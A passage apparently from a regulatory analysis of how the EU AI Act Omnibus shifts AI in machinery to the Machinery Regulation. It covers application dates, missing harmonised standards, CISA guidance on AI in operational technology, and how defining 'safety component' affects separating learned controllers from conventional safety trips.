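The Omnibus made a larger change for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will therefore not apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Omnibus did not move the pressure equipment law, so the AI Act's duties would apply directly to the vessel's controller if it is high-risk.

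| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including notified-body assessment of self-evolving safety systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses of AI that the AI Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

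Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that the move leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules in the meantime. But high-risk duties for AI in other products also start in August 2028, a year later than lawmakers originally planned, so the general postponement explains most of the gap. The risk specific to machinery is that the Commission might finish the new requirements late or make them weaker. If they were late, the AI Act's duties would not apply in their place. Ståhl and Romani's request for a timetable well before the deadline is better justified.

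Missing standards were one reason for the postponement. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had been published. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those developed for the AI Act.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model can share the exemption. The Omnibus does not specify whether new weights in an otherwise unchanged network count as such a change. A company that retrains the vessel's controller every month would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption.

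### Advice on AI in operational technology

Owners of industrial plants also have government advice that does not depend on these legal categories. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The document is not binding. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in a publication of the same title (NCSC, 2025), describes it as practical information for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

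The agencies say the risks of adding AI to such systems include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. Drift can raise the demand rate on the vessel's trip, but a bypass is more serious. If the trip keeps interrupting production, staff may switch it off, leaving the controller without a backup. A sensible precaution is to allow a bypass only for a fixed time and with a named person's approval, and to return to the conventional controller with a lower pressure setting until the trip is working again.

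### Separation and relabelling

A broad legal definition of "safety component" could discourage companies from separating control and protection. If a learned controller is high-risk with or without an independent trip, installing the trip does not reduce the manufacturer's duties under the AI Act. A company that must document and monitor the network as a safety component may be tempted to rely on it for safety and leave out the conventional equipment.

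This temptation should be weak where the hazard is severe. Without the trip, the vessel's controller would need a dangerous failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and documents written for the AI Act would not demonstrate that rate. The argument is stronger for a cheap machine that can cause only minor injuries, because the legal work might cost more than the protective equipment.

A narrow definition creates the opposite problem, because the manufacturer states the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. It could call a network a navigation aid even though the network steers a forklift around people and customers rely on it to prevent collisions. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing the definition further could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from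 behind a stack of boxes, so the driver has to brake.

Article 6(1b) of the present law covers dangerous failures whatever the manufacturer calls the system. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft guidelines, a company cannot avoid classification by dividing an AI system into modules, because authorities may treat connected AI systems as one. This need not affect a learned controller with a conventional trip, because the trip is not an AI system, but it could affect a robot whose learned planner and learned person detector exchange data.

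Authorities could address both problems by judging a component on the harm it can cause with the other protection in place. They would assume that the network gives its worst possible output, then ask whether the remaining equipment protects people reliably enough. The pallet truck would pass this test when a person is standing in front of its scanners, but fail it at a loading dock without a kerb, even if the manual describes its learned software as navigation. The company could pass by fitting a kerb.

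The part of the definition about dangerous failures appears to allow this test, but the Commission would have to state how reliable and independent the other protection must be. It could start from IEC 61508's conditions for not designating a control system as safety-related.
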